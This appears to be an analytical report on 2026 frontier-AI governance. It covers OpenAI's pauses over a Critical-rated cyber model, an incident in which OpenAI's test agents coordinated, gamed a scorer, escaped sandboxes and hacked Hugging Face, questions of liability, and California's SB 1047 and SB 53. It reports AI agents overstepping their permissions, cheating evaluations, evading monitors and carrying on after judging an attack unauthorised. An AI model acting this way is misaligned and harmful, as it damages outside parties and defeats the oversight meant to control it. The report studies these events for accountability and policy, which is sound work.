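The hacking results raised similar doubt about whether Astra had reached the higher level, Critical. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent, a system that takes actions by itself.

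OpenAI applied the framework's strongest instruction only to the part of Astra's development that did not meet its new security requirements, and the rest continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the result as a slowdown, which is more accurate than calling it a halt.

An incident in July had already disrupted OpenAI's research. Agents running on other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

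OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a further pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. It described the pause in the past tense, so outsiders apparently heard about it only once it was over. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In September it linked the two-week pause to the break-in alone, which suggests the break-in mattered more than the doubt about Astra.

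OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, partly to study how its models behaved before attempting anything larger. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. It also kept a significant number of Astra workloads on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with the workloads for safety research.

Under the new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and refer anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false, they should pause the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing costs. OpenAI described this figure more exactly as a share of the computing power used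 to run the monitored models, not of all the computing power the company uses.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's statement a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But Anthropic announced its own pauses before the end of the month.

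OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI wrote the requirements itself and judged that it had met them.

On 1 September, test results settled the doubt about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected this score was too high because the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described in the instructions, recalled a different one, and used that instead.

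The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. They could supervise the model for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra found new flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. This attack is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it closely resembles the ability that the threshold describes.

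In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and on 3 September it began rolling the model out, at first to selected customers. OpenAI had held back parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it could not rule out critical danger, then launched the model within two days of confirming the danger. It could do so because release under the framework depends on whether the safeguards are adequate for the danger, and OpenAI had spent August building them.

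OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people defending computer systems. Other customers would get a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

It is hard to judge from outside whether the safeguards were sufficient. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and monitors to catch the rest. It also acknowledged in the system card that models like Astra could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so the company's leaders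 had to judge what would "sufficiently minimize" it.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access by exploiting an error in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It also stopped running its frontier models internally. The pause was a response to this incident, not to a new finding about a capability threshold.

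OpenAI continued its commercial work. On 22 September it added information about two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card. A week later it added a section on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI could argue that its products ran under safeguards its research systems had lacked, and it had said its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Still, it was extending the uses of a Critical model while its training was at a standstill.

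During the pause, on 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. A test result triggered this decision, but it concerned the model's behaviour rather than the abilities covered by the framework's thresholds.

OpenAI had praised Astra for this kind of obedience. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra had never tried. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that such results did not prove a model reliable in other settings. The failure of Astra's successor makes that warning look justified, and also means that good behaviour in one model is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

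OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This assurance is modest because it does not rule out routes that take some effort to exploit.

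The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

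In November OpenAI set out its revised approach, which includes sandboxes for research and closer monitoring of internal use, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models in training no longer have access to the live internet, as IT之家 also reported, and staff can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company also wants safety cases to supply evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

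### Did the thresholds restrain OpenAI?

The strongest evidence that the threshold affected OpenAI's actions is the set of rules it added on 7 August. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and of tests involving tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the finding about Astra, it extended monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools and required the strictest level of security for Astra's workloads. Astra had played no part in the break-in, so the threshold probably explains these extra requirements. OpenAI also said the wider security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company looking for an excuse to carry on could have called the early test results inconclusive.

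It is harder to say how long the threshold delayed OpenAI, because the response to the break-in overlapped with the response to Astra, and the company would probably have tightened its research systems anyway. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presented the August slowdown mainly as a reaction to a model's escape from its sandbox.

One reason to think the thresholds mostly set the terms on which OpenAI proceeded is that it had no Critical standard in place. The company had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. On 18 August it promised a revision, but two weeks later it declared Astra both Critical and safe enough to release, in an announcement that still linked to the April 2025 version. Its August posts described new controls in some detail, which may count as specifying them. But OpenAI worked out those controls while applying them, so nobody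 could check Astra against a standard fixed in advance.

The framework also sets no level of ability at which OpenAI must give up on a model. Inadequate safeguards could in principle block a model indefinitely, which would be a real restraint, but the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are adequate. They judged Astra's safeguards adequate less than four weeks after the first warning.

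The second reading therefore fits the record better, though the terms were burdensome and OpenAI appears to have taken them seriously. The release of its next Critical model supports this reading. On 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to expand access over the following weeks to all approved customers of its programme for advanced security work. In August the possibility of a Critical rating had interrupted work inside the company, but by November the rating mainly affected who could use the product.

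The checks on OpenAI's judgement may be getting stronger. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations can give outsiders better evidence about whether a restriction should end, but under the 2025 framework the chief executive still makes that decision, subject to the board.

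## Who is responsible when AI agents cause harm: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They did limited damage, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack or known about it while it was happening. Investigators have since published unusually full accounts of the break-in, so it is a good test of Beck's idea of organised irresponsibility.

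### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it ran them without many of the safeguards it applies to its products.

From 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July these agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated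 in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of it.

The first agents to look for ways to cheat usually had tasks with no solution. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right code for any task, but they expected the automated scorer to reject codes obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

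Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They also used accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had contacted law enforcement and did not know which model was behind the attack. Its staff had tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them, so they used a freely available model instead.

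The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm about odd activity inside OpenAI led its security staff to the agents. The staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they had probably been investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the attack a day later. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it later paused some other training.

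### The people and companies involved

Seven groups contributed to the break-in or could have limited it. The last column lists the duties a reasonable outsider might expect of each group, though a court could define them more narrowly.

| Who | What they knew | What they controlled | Their duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff who trained the research model | They had trained it to persist and to work with other agents | The training tasks and rewards | To notice and correct dangerous habits |
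| The creators of ExploitGym | They suspected that some tasks were impossible | The tasks, but not how OpenAI ran them | To warn users of the test |
| OpenAI staff who ran the test | Many safeguards were off; past results could have told them that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks | The choice of models, tasks and safeguards, and how long agents could keep trying | To test a dangerous ability without endangering outsiders |
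| OpenAI staff who ran the research systems | By 5 July, agents had taken over a shared software service | The barriers between the agents and the internet | To keep the agents contained |
| JFrog, which makes the software for that service | Apparently nothing about the flaws until OpenAI reported one on 6 July | The software's code, but not OpenAI's copy of it | To repair flaws once it learned of them |
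| OpenAI staff who monitored the systems | An alert on 27 June led them to the agents' messages | Whether to recommend stopping the test | To pass on warnings, and stop the test if in doubt |
| Hugging Face | Nothing until the attack | The security of its own servers | To protect its users' data and tell them about a breach |

A few others contributed in small ways. Some Hugging Face users had left their passwords exposed on the internet, and a customer of Modal, a cloud company, ran an unprotected application that the agents took over and used as a base. They may have been careless, but that hardly excuses whoever took advantage of it.

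This resembles the fine division of labour that Galantino described, except that four of the seven groups worked for OpenAI. OpenAI chose what to reward in training, which tasks to set, which safeguards to leave off and how to contain the agents. JFrog, Hugging Face and the creators of ExploitGym each controlled one element and could not see how OpenAI had combined them.

The division of labour inside OpenAI mattered most. In late May, a team there saw an agent posting messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff followed an alert to the ExploitGym test and found the agents' messages, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. When the shared service failed on 4 July, responders took it offline, removed the agents' access and tightened the controls. The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating,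 or what it meant. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that these responsibilities were unclear in June.

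### Intent, foreseeability and causation

Criminal laws against hacking mostly apply to people who deliberately enter a computer system without permission. OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were doing this, and an agent is not a person whom a court can punish. The agents' written reasoning does sometimes resemble a guilty mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another agent stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then continued after a different agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical".

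Other evidence suggests that the agents did not act out of malice. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried hard to fool the scorer. Their immediate aim was also unclear at first. OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that the models had gone to Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts to study, later concluded that they mostly wanted information about the scorer. If specialists needed weeks to work out what the agents wanted, a court would struggle to infer anyone's intent from it.

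Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, said that reviews of the logs had shown AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). This is partly compatible with OpenAI's account, because OpenAI told its agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. The importance of that distinction depends on the wording of the instructions, but OpenAI's report did not include the prompt it gave the agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

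Foreseeability is easier to establish than intent. Nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face that week, and the agents used software flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. But OpenAI staff had already seen the more general danger in late May, when agents under test cooperated and reached the internet. CyberScoop reported that this behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in. Stopping the tests in June would have been closer to prevention than to precaution, since the hazard was no longer hypothetical.

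Older disasters followed a similar pattern. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on accidents such as the Chernobyl meltdown and the *Challenger* space shuttle explosion. It argues that people inside the organisations usually knew of the hazards beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. It therefore rejects the common belief that such events are freak accidents. The break-in fits this description fairly well, though OpenAI had weeks rather than years to act on its warnings.

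Causation is hard to establish because the break-in had many causes. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment were rewarded, and became more common, during a training run that contributed to the research model. It wrote only that this "may have" made the model more likely to behave in the same way during the test. The agents' habit of communicating probably came from training in which OpenAI did want them to cooperate. The impossible tasks also mattered, since 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

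Missing safeguards were another cause. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the settings it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. It also calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests.

Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents in complex systems may have no single root cause, and can happen even when every component works as specified. METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs if they can, and to check whether a developer's remedies address the real causes. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledges a full inquiry could take weeks or months. In the much smaller inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, three investigators spent six days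 at OpenAI.

Uncertainty about root causes is a serious problem for engineers, who need to know what to fix, but it is less serious for assigning responsibility. Courts can hold a defendant liable for harm that also had other causes. Here OpenAI had chosen the training, the tasks and the safeguards, so responsibility traces back to the company whichever of these mattered most.

### Incidents at other developers

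Other cases from 2026 are less clear-cut. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The developer is again easy to identify. Anthropic also revealed in October that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July.

An outside testing company, Irregular, was also involved in the cases at Meta and Google. Outside testers can make an evaluation more credible, but they also divide control over it. If an agent escapes, the developer and the tester can blame each other, with the developer pointing to weak containment and the tester to the model's behaviour. Irregular's involvement brings these cases closer to Beck's description than the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI both built the model and ran the test. Testing by a public body is not necessarily safer. LawAI, an institute that studies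 law and AI, listed the British government's AI Security Institute with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that had announced serious containment failures that summer.

The Australian case involved the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred in June, but the government received notice only on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it found the connection, but even that was a week after the worst of the attack. Until the owner of a system hears of a breach, it cannot respond by changing passwords, checking records or warning the public, and whoever caused the breach controls the evidence.

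### Who has asked for an account

The FTC has gone furthest. On 30 September, a senior official confirmed that it was investigating the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the group that had investigated the break-in. According to Infobae, Reuters called this the first official American law-enforcement action over AI agents that had escaped control. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

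By 4 November the agency had brought no case against either company and announced no dates for the testimony. The threat still had some effect. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing documents that the investigation might bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC's powers do not obviously cover the break-in. It can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has sued firms that failed to protect consumers' data. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reported that the investigation focuses on whether the companies took reasonable precautions to protect users from unpredictable behaviour. But the main victim in July was Hugging Face, another technology company, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The FTC may find it easier to show that a developer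 misled customers about safety than that it treated Hugging Face unfairly.

Officials moved faster where the alleged harm was more familiar. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children.

The US Senate and an Australian parliamentary hearing have also sought explanations. Legislators can question companies in public and change the law, but they do not decide who is liable for a past breach. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. According to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report based on Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was considering formal proceedings in December or January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. It exempts some research, but the sources thought the incidents might count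 as a failure to assess risks.

In all these inquiries, the developer has to hand over information, but an authority still has to prove that the developer broke a rule before it can impose a penalty. OpenAI itself imposed the main restrictions after the break-in and decided when they could end. A White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs also ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Infobae noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had been slow to report some of theirs.

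### Was this organised irresponsibility?

In several ways the break-in does not fit Beck's theory. Engineers could repair the breach and an accountant could estimate its cost, unlike the hazards he had in mind. OpenAI also did not "manage" to escape responsibility, in Galantino's phrase. It announced its role within a day of discovering it, published a long report and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

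The theory explains more about what happened before the attack. The people at OpenAI who knew of the danger, those who had the authority to stop the tests and those who understood what the messages meant seem to have been different people. Each may have done a defensible job. The staff on call in June saw unusual hacking, which an unusual hacking test could be expected to produce, and the responders in July repaired a failed service. Beck described this kind of gap between institutions, but it can also exist within a single large company.

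He was also interested in who decides what counts as proof, which in this case was largely OpenAI. The company set the dates that METR and Redwood could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. Greenblatt said the subjects outside the inquiry's scope included the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. They also thanked OpenAI for unusually generous access. Even so, investigators who need a company's invitation are in a weak position to ask the questions that matter most for blame.

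Even identifying OpenAI took some luck. Hugging Face had wondered whether the attacker was using a commercial model or a freely available one. It learned the answer because OpenAI found the stolen passwords, contacted Hugging Face and compared findings. If an anonymous user had run similar agents on a freely available model, there might have been no developer to come forward.

The opposing view is that describing responsibility as diffuse only helps OpenAI. On this view, OpenAI is clearly responsible because it built the agents, told them to hack and failed to contain them, and the authorities only have to act. Ferguson has come close to this position by suggesting that developers should be liable when agents they have instructed in cybersecurity tests go on to hack others and cause harm. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI also thinks public authorities have too little power. He argues that voluntary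 reports "have proven insufficient" and calls for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate serious cases.

This view is largely right about the Hugging Face break-in, because one company had both the knowledge and the control, even if its departments did not share them. It is less convincing when a developer and an outside company run a test together, and even less so in a case like the engineered epidemic, to which several companies would each contribute.

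Besides the lack of enforcement, the laws themselves fit this case poorly. Hacking laws focus on a person's intent, the FTC mainly protects consumers, and European law makes some exceptions for research. A negligence claim would fit better, because it would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care after the warnings of May and June. Hugging Face is the obvious party to bring one, whoever should ultimately pay for such damage. But it has worked closely with OpenAI since July and has joined the company's programme for trusted cybersecurity users. OpenAI's post admitting the attack included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration.

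## California's move from the vetoed SB 1047 to the transparency law SB 53

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large AI model if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a replacement, SB 53, which requires developers to explain how they manage such risks but lets them decide whether to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so the change mattered beyond the state.

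### What SB 1047 would have required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining one of these, if the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost over $10 million. The bill's duties would have applied to any model above these thresholds, even without evidence that the particular model was dangerous.

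SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The definition excluded harm where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

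SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

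The term "unreasonable" comes from negligence law, and it made the bill milder than strong precaution. Developers would not have needed a licence or had to prove a model harmless. They would have first judged for themselves what was unreasonable, and the state's attorney general could then have challenged that judgement in court. Courts would have had to consider how good a developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Comparing developers with one another could have let standards slip across the whole industry, the same danger that Stelling and colleagues saw in companies' own policies.

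Other provisions would have kept the state informed about what developers were doing. Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general an annual statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers would have been protected from retaliation for taking their concerns to the state. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the size thresholds.

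SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and at 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that spent $200 million on that computing power would have faced up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order to stop the violation.

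Several clauses of SB 1047 addressed the problem that Beck called organised irresponsibility. In the epidemic example, the developer could blame the software firm for weakening the safeguards. The bill would have required developers to consider in their own tests what others might later do to a model, including removing its safeguards. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions back to it, and they could not have used contracts to pass their liability to customers. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who was using enough of it to train a covered model. The bill would not have found the man who started the epidemic, but it would have made it harder for the companies to deny responsibility.

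### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he objected to the bill's size threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply stringent standards to a large system even when it performed basic tasks.

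Newsom's other objection was that rules should be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". He was also protective of the industry, and his veto message began by claiming that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Silicon Valley had opposed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

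Newsom's objection about size looks weak in hindsight, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and also ignores how people use a model. The two bills differ in the duties that follow from crossing the threshold. His point about evidence is stronger, but a governor who won't wait for a catastrophe has to accept evidence other than statistics, such as tests of what models can do and reports of near misses. In 2024 the state had no reliable way to obtain either.

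### The California report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It drew on many case studies to propose principles for "evidence-based" legislation, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

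Much of the California AI policy report's advice was about obtaining evidence. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists its recommendations of transparency, a system for reporting adverse events, and thresholds that adapt as the technology changes. This approach is close to anticipatory governance.

The report gave Wiener a design that Newsom could accept and some of the justification that Newsom had found missing. In the new law, the legislature wrote that the group had "recommended sound principles" and cited the report as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. But the law carried out the slogan's call for trust more fully than its call for verification, because developers must describe how they use outside assessors but do not have to use any.

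### What SB 53 requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later retraining, regardless of what the models cost. Most of the heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates.

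SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. "More than 50 people" is clearer than SB 1047's "mass casualties", but the financial threshold is twice as high. The word "foreseeable" is also a poor fit for a law about new dangers, because it may exclude those that nobody thought of.

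SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be.

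Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These reports are exempt from California's public records law.

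SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can tell state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. SB 53 therefore puts a burden of proof on developers in retaliation disputes, but it does not require them to prove that a model is safe.

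A large developer that breaks the rules, including its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Since a "large" developer has annual revenue of at least $500 million, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue.

### What was lost between the two

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a "stricter version of the new law", which understates the difference. SB 1047 had a rule against releasing a model that was too dangerous, which SB 53 lacks. If SB 1047 had been in force in September 2026, the attorney general could have asked a court whether OpenAI was taking an unreasonable risk by releasing GPT-6 Astra, which the company had rated Critical for hacking. Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask only whether OpenAI published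 what it had to, told the truth and followed its own framework.

A company's framework can still restrict it, because SB 53 makes voluntary if-then commitments enforceable. If the company promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, breaking that promise now violates state law. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken a promise later if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its general pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026, without breaking this rule. Penalties for broken promises may also encourage companies to make vaguer ones. The phrase "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in several companies' policies, would be hard to enforce.

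The legislature also dropped the annual audits, the shutdown requirement, the checks on customers who rent computing power, and the ban on passing liability to customers. It removed the provision letting the state change the size thresholds by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is much narrower than SB 1047's, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Agents that attack an outside company during a test arguably fit that description. Most of SB 53's definition requires death, injury or a full catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model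 that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Since Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, even though a state needs evidence of such near misses if it hopes to learn before a catastrophe.

SB 53 improved on SB 1047 in one respect, by extending the ban on misleading statements beyond those about a developer's safety protocol. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can therefore act against a company that reassures the public when its own tests suggest there is a danger.

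### The new law in use, and its rivals

It is still hard to tell how well SB 53 works. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first incident summary, which will be anonymized and aggregated, until 2027. The watchdog group alleged a violation of SB 53 in its disputed complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, but the law does not let private groups take such claims to court.

Two other California bills addressed the lack of outside checks. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a public register of AI auditors and require them to be independent of the companies they audit. Neither bill would restore the rule against releasing a dangerous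 model.

Other states have moved in the same direction. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's corresponding measure is SB 315.

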